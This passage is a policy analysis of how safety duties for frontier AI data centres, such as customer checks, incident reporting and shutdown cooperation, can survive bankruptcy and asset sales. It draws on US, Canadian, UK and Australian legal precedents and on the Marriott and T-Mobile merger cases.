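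US pollution law offers a rule for when lenders should take on the duties themselves. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable for cleaning up a borrower's site merely because it could influence how the borrower handled waste. Banks complained that they could no longer lend safely to industrial companies. In 1996 Congress protected lenders from this liability if they hold a claim on a site without managing it. They keep this protection if they foreclose and run the business, as long as they try to sell it at the earliest commercially reasonable time.

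A similar rule for data centres could exempt a lender from duties while it only collects interest and looks for a buyer. The exemption should end when the lender chooses a customer, sets the compliance budget or takes over the power controls. It should also be shorter than the pollution exemption, because cleaning up contaminated soil can usually wait for a new owner, while an unverified customer can start training a model the same day.

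### What bankruptcy does to a duty

A troubled American company can file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Its managers usually stay in charge, with most of the powers and duties of a trustee, whom a court can appoint to replace them. Filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from collecting debts or seizing property. Lenders to the hypothetical chip company would then need the court's permission to repossess its chips. They would have a fairly strong case, because the chips lose value quickly and the company might have no money to compensate them for the delay.

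The automatic stay in bankruptcy does not prevent a government agency from enforcing laws that protect public safety. An agency could still order a bankrupt operator to cut off a customer, and ask a court to enforce the order. It could also have a court set a fine, but could not collect it during the bankruptcy case. A separate statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires the trustee to manage the property according to state law, as its owner would have to. If California had enacted the duties for cluster operators in SB 1047, they would have continued to apply in bankruptcy. Some courts have held that this statute covers only a trustee who is running a business, not one winding it up. A state law should therefore specify what must happen when a facility closes.

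Paying for compliance is harder. The cost of obeying the law during the case normally ranks ahead of ordinary unsecured debts, but it doesn't come out of the lenders' collateral unless the spending benefits them or they agree. At a heavily indebted data centre, nearly everything is collateral, so the lenders effectively control the budget. Companies in Chapter 11 often ask the court to approve 13 weeks of spending at a time. Compliance at the hypothetical facility would cost $750,000 over that period. A regulator should ask for that sum at the first hearing, before the lenders and managers settle on a budget without it.

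A promise in a contract is weaker than a duty in law, because a bankrupt company can reject contracts it no longer wants. Rejection counts as a breach, so the other party can claim damages, but it usually has to share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. If an operator had promised to report every break-in to an AI developer and then rejected the contract in bankruptcy, the reports would stop and the developer would get only a small payment, perhaps years later.

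However, a company generally can't keep the useful parts of a contract and reject the rest. If the duty to report break-ins is in the lease that brings in all the rent, the operator has to keep both or lose both. If the duty is in a side agreement, the operator can drop it and lose little. The same applies to a buyer, because a bankrupt company can usually transfer a contract even if the contract forbids it, but only as a whole. A regulator that has to rely on contracts should put the safety terms in the lease or the power supply agreement, which any buyer will need.

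It is less certain what happens to a mitigation agreement, which is partly a contract and partly an act of regulation. A comparable dispute arose when FirstEnergy Solutions, an Ohio power company, went bankrupt in 2018 and wanted to reject costly, federally regulated energy contracts. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the bankruptcy court could permit the rejection, but had to consider the public interest and invite the energy regulator's opinion. A government could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the agreement's promises in a licence or a legal order.

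A bankruptcy court can also let a buyer take property "free and clear" of claims against the seller. When American Airlines bought the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA in 2001, it did not have to honour TWA's discrimination settlements. The buyer of a data centre could similarly avoid fines for incidents the seller had failed to report. But a law that applied to whoever ran the site would still bind the buyer, and government lawyers often ask the court to confirm this in the sale order.

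The table compares the two kinds of obligation at each stage of a bankruptcy.

| Stage | Duty in law on whoever runs the site | Promise in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| The company files | Regulator can still enforce it, but cannot collect fines | Other party must usually stop enforcing it |
| The company keeps operating | Binds the company or its trustee | Lasts only if the company keeps the contract |
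| A buyer takes the site | Binds the buyer from its first day | Passes only if the buyer takes that contract |
| The trustee walks away | Courts may prevent this if it endangers the public | Other party is left with a claim for damages |

A legal duty can also weaken once its holder has lost the site. William Kovacs ran a hazardous waste dump in Ohio and ignored an order to clean it up. The state had a receiver appointed to take over the site, and Kovacs then filed for bankruptcy. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state was in effect seeking only money from him, because he could no longer do the work himself, and that bankruptcy could cancel the debt. An operator that has lost its chips is in much the same position. A regulator should seek an order while the operator still controls the machines, and should not replace it with a demand for payment.

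### The limits on walking away

A bankruptcy trustee can normally abandon property that is worth less than the debts secured on it. Quanta Resources processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey. After it went bankrupt, its trustee found that the New York site held more than 70,000 gallons of oil contaminated with toxic PCBs. Nobody wanted to buy the site, so the trustee abandoned it, removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The city and state of New York spent about $2.5 million on the cleanup.

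In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. The majority added in a footnote that this exception is narrow, covering imminent and identifiable harm but not a possible future breach.

That wording would help enforce some duties more than others. If a trustee wanted to dismiss the guards at a data centre that still held a dangerous model, a regulator could point to a specific hazard. It would be harder to object to a trustee who stopped checking customers, because the harm would depend on who the customers were. Lower courts have also disagreed about how much a trustee must spend before abandoning a property, and the Supreme Court did not say in *Midlantic* where the money should come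 from.

Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2019. Redwater Energy, a small oil and gas company in Alberta, owed its main lender about C$5 million when it failed. Its receiver wanted to sell the best wells for the lender's benefit and disclaim the rest, which would have cost more to plug and clean up than the good wells were worth. The court decided by five votes to two that the provincial regulator was enforcing a public duty and was not an ordinary creditor. Redwater's estate had to use its money for the cleanup before paying the lender.

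The dissenting judges thought the regulator was in substance claiming money, and that the ruling upset the order of payment set by federal bankruptcy law. Lenders can respond to such a ruling by charging more or lending less to companies with old wells. This objection would be weak for the hypothetical facility, where a year of compliance work costs 0.2% of what the operator owes, so always putting compliance first would cost lenders little.

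Even under *Redwater*, an insolvent company can only carry out the duties it has money for. Redwater's estate was too small to clean up all the wells, so an industry-funded association was left with much of the work. The case also concerned a task that somebody else could do later at roughly the same cost.

### Cyxtera

Cyxtera Technologies is the best precedent for the bankruptcy of a large data centre company. The investment firms BC Partners and Medina Capital created it in 2017, when they bought a group of data centres from the telecoms company CenturyLink for about $2.2 billion. When it filed for Chapter 11 in New Jersey in June 2023, it had more than 60 sites, around 2,300 customers and roughly $1 billion of debt. It rented most of its buildings, so it had to pay landlords as well as lenders.

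Cyxtera kept its data centres running during the case while it looked for a buyer and reviewed its leases. In November 2023 Brookfield, a Canadian investment group with large infrastructure holdings, agreed to buy most of the business for $775 million. The sale closed in January 2024, about seven months after the filing. Brookfield combined Cyxtera with another of its data centre companies under the name Centersquare.

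What happened to Cyxtera's data centres varied by building. Brookfield bought four of the buildings from one landlord, Digital Realty, for about $275 million. Digital Realty paid $55 million to take over Cyxtera's operations in its buildings in Singapore and Frankfurt, and the parties agreed to end some other leases early. Depending on the site, customers could therefore end up with Brookfield or Digital Realty as their provider, or have to move out by a set date. If Cyxtera had owed safety duties as a company, a regulator would have needed to check what happened to each building to find out who should now perform them.

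Cyxtera, a large operator, went through bankruptcy without abandoning its customers, which is encouraging for continuity. But most of those customers owned the computers they kept in Cyxtera's buildings, so Cyxtera's lenders had no claim on them. A company that rents out its own chips is easier to break up, and its lenders may not wait seven months while the chips lose value.

### Money set aside in advance

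Financial assurance is money, a bond or a guarantee that a company provides in advance to cover the cost of a duty if the company fails. Owners of American nuclear plants must provide it for decommissioning, the work of dismantling a reactor and cleaning up the site. The owner usually pays into a trust fund reserved for that work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum for each reactor and checks the balance every two years while the plant operates.

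The trust protects the money from the owner's creditors, but the fund can still fall short. In 2009, after stock markets fell, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. When Entergy closed Vermont Yankee in 2014, it estimated that decommissioning would cost about $1.24 billion, including the care of used fuel, and the fund held about $665 million. Entergy planned to leave the plant standing for decades while the fund grew, but in 2019 it sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition company that promised to finish decommissioning much sooner.

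Assurance fails more completely when it is only a company's promise to pay. Several US states let large coal companies "self-bond", or guarantee their own cleanup costs based on the strength of their balance sheets. Alpha Natural Resources had about $411 million in self-bonds in Wyoming when it went bankrupt in 2015, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million. Taxpayers were exposed to most of the cost for a time, though Alpha later reorganised and a successor took over the mines. A parent company's guarantee for a data centre would have the same weakness, because the parent is likely to fail at the same time as the subsidiary that runs it.

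A bond for the hypothetical facility could be small. Suppose it had to cover six months of compliance work ($1.5 million) and six months of guards and a few engineers ($3 million). If an insurer charged 1% to 3% a year for this $4.5 million bond, the operator would pay $45,000 to $135,000 a year, or at most 4.5% of its compliance budget. The bond should pay the regulator or a standby contractor directly, so that the money stays out of the bankrupt company's estate. It would not cover electricity for the chips, which the regulator could leave switched off.

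### Keeping former owners liable

The UK can also make past owners pay for decommissioning offshore oil and gas platforms. Under the Petroleum Act 1998, the government can require a field's owners to plan and carry out the work, and each of them is liable for the whole cost. If they can't pay, the government can make companies that have already sold their stakes do so. A large oil company that sells an ageing field to a small one therefore has reason to check the buyer's finances, and usually demands security.

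The protection is expensive for sellers and buyers because it can tie up money or bank guarantees for decades. It also leaves the public with part of the cost. The industry regulator estimates the remaining cost of decommissioning at roughly £40 billion, and the National Audit Office reported in 2019 that tax relief on decommissioning would cost the government about £24 billion. Former owners can go bankrupt too, so the system is safest when at least one of them is large.

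Australia had no such rule in 2016, when Woodside, one of its biggest energy companies, sold an old offshore oil vessel, the Northern Endeavour, and its fields to a small company. The buyer collapsed three years later. The government had to take over the work and charged the whole offshore industry a levy to pay for it. In 2021 Parliament passed a law that lets the government call former owners back to do such work.

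Even where sellers are liable, they may have to fight to collect on the security they obtained. Apache sold its shallow-water fields in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy in 2013. Fieldwood later went bankrupt, and the US government ordered Apache to decommission wells that it no longer owned. Apache had bonds to cover much of the cost, but some of the insurers that issued them went to court in 2023 to avoid paying.

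Seller liability would discourage an infrastructure fund from selling a data centre to a buyer that could not run it safely, and would make it harder for the fund to escape the cost of neglect by selling early. But a claim could arrive after the fund has closed and nobody is left to pay it, so the law could require the seller to leave part of the price in a trust for five years. At the hypothetical facility, $15 million would cover five years of the compliance budget. If the buyer borrowed $1.5 billion towards the price, that $15 million would be less than 1% of the price.

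### How far money can replace the work

These remedies suit decommissioning because the hazard stays in place and the work can wait. If a platform is not removed on time, the government can hire any competent contractor to remove it later. Money can also cover some customer verification. If an operator fails, a contractor can recheck its customers over the following weeks, but it cannot undo what an unsuitable customer did in the meantime.

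Incident reports lose their value much faster. A contractor hired a month after a break-in may be able to work out what happened, but by then the thieves could have copied the stolen model many times. The European rules and the proposed British rules require a first warning within 24 hours, and few companies could even sign a contract with a replacement in that time. CoreWeave's lenders, by comparison, give its subsidiary 90 days to replace a lost management agreement.

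Cooperating with a shutdown is the hardest safety duty for someone else to perform in the owner's place. A former owner, however wealthy, has no right to enter the site, and an insurer can only pay money. The regulator needs a standby operator that has already signed a contract, visited the site and practised cutting off one customer. A bond can pay that operator from the first hour of a bankruptcy, but the operator also needs to have the right passwords by then.

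## Handing over records, staff and shutdown controls

A buyer, like a standby operator, needs the means to carry out its legal duties. Those duties may bind the buyer as soon as the sale closes, but by then the staff who knew the customers may have left and the logs may be on the seller's computers. T-Mobile and Marriott both had clear legal duties after large mergers and failed to perform them while they were still combining two businesses.

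### T-Mobile and Sprint

T-Mobile US, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, needed clearance from CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, to merge with Sprint. T-Mobile signed a mitigation agreement in 2018, and T-Mobile (2018) announced the clearance that December. The merger closed in April 2020.

The breaches began four months later. CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed to take proper measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021. It also found that the company failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate them and limit the harm. The $60 million penalty, which CFIUS disclosed in August 2024, was the committee's largest ever, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024).

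T-Mobile blamed technical problems while integrating Sprint. It said they affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter "in a timely manner". CFIUS has not published the deadline or the length of the delay, so outsiders cannot judge whether the report was timely. If T-Mobile is right about the cause, the riskiest time for a safety duty is the first year after closing, when the new owner is changing the systems the duty depends on. The penalty became public more than three years after the last breach, and by then a fund that had bought the company might have sold it again.

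### Marriott and Starwood

The hotel company Marriott announced on 16 November 2015 that it would buy its rival Starwood for $12.2 billion. Four days later, Starwood told customers that intruders had spent 14 months in its network and reached the payment card details of more than 40,000 people. According to the *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, Marriott spent the ten months before the deal closed reviewing Starwood's security, including the failures behind that breach.

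The review missed a second intrusion, which had begun in July 2014. When the sale closed on 23 September 2016, Marriott took control of the network, but the intruders stayed for almost two more years. They installed malicious software on more than 480 systems at 58 locations. Marriott discovered them on 7 September 2018, when a monitoring tool flagged an attempt to export guests' data. They exported more three days later. The breach exposed 339 million guest records, including more than 5 million unencrypted passport numbers.

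Marriott bought the whole company, so Starwood's legal duties survived the sale. But Marriott did not know that intruders were in the network it had bought. The FTC blamed poor monitoring and logging, which let them go undetected for years and later made it impossible to establish everything they had taken.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Marriott £18.4 million in 2020. Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) explains that the fine covered only the last four months of the intrusion, after new European data protection rules took effect. Marriott argued that it was about to retire Starwood's system and that a contractor, Accenture, managed it, but the ICO accepted neither point as an excuse. Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020) reports that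 the ICO also rejected the idea that a buyer has to investigate only just after the purchase. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre whose buyer plans to replace the access system in six months, because the old system has to work until then.

Alston & Bird's *FTC and State AGs Settle with Marriott over Starwood Data Breaches* (2024) reports that Marriott also paid American states $52 million. The two payments together were less than 1% of what Marriott paid for Starwood, so fines alone would not have justified a much more thorough search before the deal closed.

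### Customer files

Egan and Heim propose that providers keep a file on each customer, including the home addresses and identity numbers of the customer's owners. A buyer also needs the seller's monitoring records, because it cannot notice unusual activity without knowing what is usual. Egan and Heim would have providers keep records of customers they refused, too. A seller could easily leave these out, since refused customers bring in no rent, but without them a refused customer could apply again after the sale and the buyer would not know about the refusal.

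In a share sale, the customer files stay with the operator, provided they are on its own systems and not its parent's. In an asset sale, the seller has to transfer them, and privacy law limits how it can do so. Under European and British law, the buyer becomes responsible for the personal data it receives, needs a lawful reason to hold it and must usually inform the people concerned. A legal duty to verify customers would be a lawful reason. Before the sale closes, the buyer has a weaker case for seeing the files because the sale may fall through. If the two companies compete, antitrust law may also forbid them to exchange customer details. An independent reviewer could read the files and tell the buyer only which ones were inadequate.

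Secrecy rules could also stop a seller from warning the buyer about a suspicious customer. US law generally bars banks from revealing that they have reported a customer as suspicious. A data centre law that copied this rule would need an exception allowing the seller to tell the buyer about such reports.

A bank that buys customers from another bank also has to decide whether to check them again. JMLSG's *Guidance Part I* (2020), the British finance industry's handbook on money-laundering rules, treats this as a separate topic. In Britain, the buyer can usually rely on the seller's checks if it receives the records and tests a sample of them. If the sampled checks are poor, the buyer has to check every customer.

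Sampling saves a bank with a million customers a great deal of work, but it would save a frontier compute facility very little. Suppose the AI developer at the hypothetical facility sublets spare capacity to 40 companies, and four of their files are false. If the buyer checked 21 files at random, the chance of missing all four would be:

(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 4%

The buyer would therefore have to check more than half the files to be 95% sure of finding a single false one, so it might as well check them all. It could start with the customers that use the most computing power, and refuse any request for more until it had checked the customer making it. It should also check customers again when they change later. The Jersey Financial Services Commission requires financial firms to identify a customer again when the customer's ownership or control changes, or when the firm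 doubts its records.

Some customers may be connected to the buyer. The Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Partnership, which led the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, has Microsoft and xAI among its members, and both need large amounts of computing power. Such customers are easy to identify, but the operator's staff may find it hard to refuse or report a company that part-owns their employer. Before closing, the buyer should list every customer in which it, its investors or its lenders hold a significant stake. The operator's independent directors, or an outside reviewer, should then make decisions about those customers. Abroad, the list would also help identify customers with a Chinese parent, whom the November 2026 remote-access rule may cover.

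The buyer may also compete with the tenant, and the customer files would show how much computing power the tenant uses. The compliance team should keep those files away from the parent company's commercial staff.

### Open incidents and the reporting clock

Suppose the hypothetical facility is in Europe and an asset sale is due to close at noon. At 10 p.m. the night before, a guard finds that somebody has forced a door. The operator has 24 hours to send an early warning, so the deadline falls ten hours after the seller has handed over the building and the logs. By then only the buyer can investigate, but the seller may not have told the buyer about the break-in, and each may assume that the other will report it.

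The simplest rule would require the buyer to send the incident report by the original deadline and the seller to tell the buyer everything it knows about the incident. The seller should remain liable until the regulator receives the first warning. The regulator might get two reports of the same incident, but that is much better than getting none. In a share sale, the same company has the duty throughout, but the person who normally sends its reports may work for the old owner.

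The law also has to define when the reporting deadline starts to run. Accenture told Marriott about the alert on 8 September 2018, and Marriott notified the ICO on 22 November, 75 days later. The ICO at first proposed to find that Marriott had missed the 72-hour deadline, but dropped the point because, as Clifford Chance explain, Marriott had known there was an incident but not that it had compromised personal data. Marriott wanted the 72 hours to start only when a company was "reasonably certain" of a breach, while the ICO preferred an earlier point, when the company can reasonably conclude that a breach is likely.

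Both tests depend on what the company knows, so a company with poor logs gets more time to report than one with good logs. For a data centre, the reporting period should start when anybody working for the operator discovers an intrusion, and the operator should supply the details later. The seller's knowledge should also count as the buyer's once the sale closes, so that the sale doesn't restart the reporting period.

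The seller should give the buyer and the regulator a list of open incidents, showing which reports it has sent and which are still due. The list should include unexplained alerts, because the seller may have an intrusion it has not noticed, as Starwood did. For the same reason, the buyer should hire specialists to search the network for intruders before closing. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Marriott, which became final in December 2024, requires Marriott to assess the security of every company it acquires that handles personal information. Marriott must fix the gaps in an acquired system before using it on its own network.

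Investigators may need logs that are several years old. Intruders had been in Starwood's network for about 26 months when its sale to Marriott closed, and for just over four years when Marriott found them. By then, a company that kept logs for only one year would have deleted any record of how they got in. Keeping logs for five years might have preserved that record. The seller should stop deleting logs once it starts negotiating a sale, and give a complete copy to an outside custodian before anyone shuts down the old systems. The custodian can record a digital fingerprint of each file so that any later change can be detected.

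### Staff, passwords and drills

In 2013 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to have an independent security director on Sprint's board as a condition of buying control of Sprint, according to eWeek's *Sprint, Softbank Enter National Security Agreement, Move on to FCC*. The director would oversee compliance and be the government's contact. A data centre needs a similar person to handle shutdown orders, with a deputy on every shift.

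Owners can leave such a post empty. In 2024 CFIUS imposed an $8.5 million penalty on a company whose majority shareholders had organised the removal of all its independent directors. This left the company without a security director or a working security committee, so nobody could carry out the oversight its mitigation agreement required. The buyer of a data centre should therefore have to name a replacement before it dismisses anyone responsible for shutdowns. It may also need to pay people to stay. A $50,000 bonus for each of six people would cost $300,000, a tenth of the hypothetical facility's yearly compliance budget.

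On closing day, access to the controls must pass from the seller's staff to the buyer's. If the seller's accounts close before the buyer's staff have access, there may be several hours when nobody can isolate a customer. If the accounts stay open too long, an intruder may use them. The FTC found that Marriott and Starwood had repeatedly been slow to close former employees' accounts. The buyer's staff should test their own access and then close the seller's accounts the same day, except those of named people who are still helping. The buyer's staff also need the physical keys, the accounts with software suppliers and control of the phone numbers that receive one-time login codes.

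The operator also needs a contractual right to cut off its tenant. Data centre leases usually promise continuous power and compensation for interruptions, so an operator could owe its tenant money for obeying a shutdown order. The lease should allow the operator to suspend service on a lawful order without paying compensation, and should require the tenant to put the same term in its contracts with subtenants. Some tenants will resist. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), written mainly for buyers of AI companies, lists suspension rights among the terms to review, and such buyers will want those rights to be narrow.

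A drill is the best test of whether these arrangements work. The regulator sends a test order, and the officer on duty confirms that it is genuine, finds the machines that one customer is using and switches them off. The officer then checks the power readings, saves the logs and restores the service. The regulator records how long this took and whether any other customer lost service. Before the sale closes, the seller's staff should run the drill while the buyer watches, because antitrust law may forbid the buyer from giving orders at a company it does not yet own. After the sale, the buyer's staff should run it without help.

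At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a drill that switches off 1,000 of the facility's 50,000 chips for an hour would cost $3,000 in lost computing. But the chips in a large training run work in sync, so losing 1,000 could stop all 50,000 and cost $150,000. The operator could hold most drills during planned maintenance or on machines that the tenant has set aside. Those drills are easier than a real shutdown, so the regulator should occasionally order a drill during normal work.

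### Contract terms and who can enforce them

Until a law requires these steps, the parties would have to put them in their contracts. The sale agreement could make the file transfer and the first drill conditions of closing, so that the buyer does not have to pay until the seller has completed them. However, a buyer in a hurry could waive conditions that exist for its benefit. Sellers also dislike conditions that depend on outsiders. Mayer Brown calls it "aggressive" to make closing depend on a compute provider's consent, and a seller would probably feel the same about a drill that a regulator had to approve.

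A transfer can fail at closing even when the government is a party to the agreement. In another CFIUS case from 2024, a foreign buyer and other companies had promised that certain sensitive assets would go to a protected subsidiary. They failed to ensure this at closing, which risked giving the buyer access to the assets. The companies agreed to an $18 million penalty, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the buyer agreed to sell its stake in the subsidiary. A data centre's regulator should check on closing day that the logs and shutdown controls have reached the right company.

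The buyer can accept the duties in a deed, a formal document that English law enforces even if the person receiving the promise gave nothing in return. If the deed is addressed to the regulator, the regulator can sue the buyer directly, normally within 12 years of a breach rather than the six allowed for an ordinary contract. In the United States, an agreement to assume the duties could give the regulator an express right to enforce it. Either document should require the buyer to obtain the same promise from the next buyer. A deed from a company with no money or staff is worth little, so the fund that controls the buyer should sign too.

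Under a transitional services agreement, the seller keeps supplying systems or staff for a fee after the sale. Such agreements often last months, but Marriott did not finish absorbing Starwood's systems until December 2018, more than two years after closing. Services that support the safety duties should continue until the buyer has passed its own drill, and the seller should not be able to withdraw them over a payment dispute. The buyer would still be responsible for the result, as Marriott was for Accenture's work.

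A provider can use consent clauses in compute contracts to check a customer's new owner before continuing service. According to Mayer Brown, many of these contracts treat a change of control of the customer as a transfer that needs the provider's consent. Some say that the provider may not withhold consent unreasonably, so they should also say that a failed customer check is a reasonable ground for refusal. Mayer Brown also advises buyers to stop the AI company from accepting new obligations in return for consent without the buyer's approval. That term needs an exception for safety duties, or a buyer could use it to block a check that the provider wanted.

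| Term | What it can secure | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of closing | File transfer, incident list, first drill | The party it protects, by refusing to close | That party can waive it |
| Deed from the buyer | All three duties after closing | The regulator, if the deed is addressed to it | The buyer may have no money or staff |
| Transitional services | Logs, software, experienced engineers | The buyer | May end before the buyer is ready |
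| Consent clause in a compute contract | A check on a customer's new owner | The compute provider | The provider may not want to lose the customer |

Buyers and sellers enforce contracts to protect their own money. If a buyer discovers that the seller's customer checks were false, it may demand a lower price, but it has little reason to tell the government or to remove a customer who pays on time. The people that customer might harm have no contract with anyone involved. A regulator therefore needs rights that do not depend on the buyer or the seller.

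The FTC's order is a good model for those rights. It binds Marriott's successors for 20 years. The FTC can demand records within ten days, interview staff who agree, and approve the outside assessor who reviews Marriott's security every two years. FTC staff may also pose as customers. A data centre regulator with the same right could test customer verification by applying for computing power under a false identity. Operators might object to the deception, but a regulator that only reads paperwork can miss careless checks.

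The order has two weaknesses as a model for data centres. The FTC obtained these rights more than eight years after Marriott bought Starwood, and only because of the breaches. Marriott also has until 14 days after selling one of its businesses to report the sale, which is too late for a regulator that wants to watch a drill before the sale closes.

### A timetable for the hypothetical facility

Suppose the fund sells the building and operating business as assets to another fund, and the sale closes on 1 July 2027. The AI developer remains the tenant and still sublets to 40 companies. The last deadline, at 180 days, matches the time the FTC gave Marriott to set up its full security programme. The buyer gets no grace period for incident reports or shutdown orders.

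| Date in 2027 | Days from closing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | −90 | Seller tells the regulator about the sale and stops deleting logs; buyer lists customers linked to its investors and lenders |
| 17 May | −45 | Independent reviewer starts on the customer files and past refusals; specialists search the network for intruders |
| 1 June | −30 | Buyer names its shutdown officer and deputies and signs the deed; seller and tenant add any missing suspension rights to the lease |
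| 17 June | −14 | Seller's staff run a shutdown drill while the buyer and regulator watch |
| 30 June | −1 | Seller delivers the customer files and the list of open incidents, and gives a copy of the logs to the custodian |
| 1 July | 0 | Buyer's staff test their access before the buyer pays, then close the seller's accounts; the deed takes effect and reporting deadlines keep running |
| 2 July | +1 | Buyer confirms to the regulator who is on duty and that it has sent every report due so far |
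| 8 July | +7 | Buyer's staff run a drill at night without the seller's help |
| 29 July | +28 | Buyer finishes rechecking the largest subtenants, and the outside reviewer finishes those linked to the buyer |
| 29 September | +90 | Buyer finishes rechecking all 40 subtenants and has the developer cut off any that failed |
| 28 December | +180 | Independent assessor reports to the regulator, which has also held an unannounced drill; transitional services end if the buyer has passed |

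If the seller fails the drill on 17 June, it has two weeks to fix the problem before the closing date has to move. A failure on 8 July is harder to fix because the seller has already been paid by then. The buyer should therefore hold back part of the price until the July drill succeeds, so that the seller has a reason to send its engineers back.
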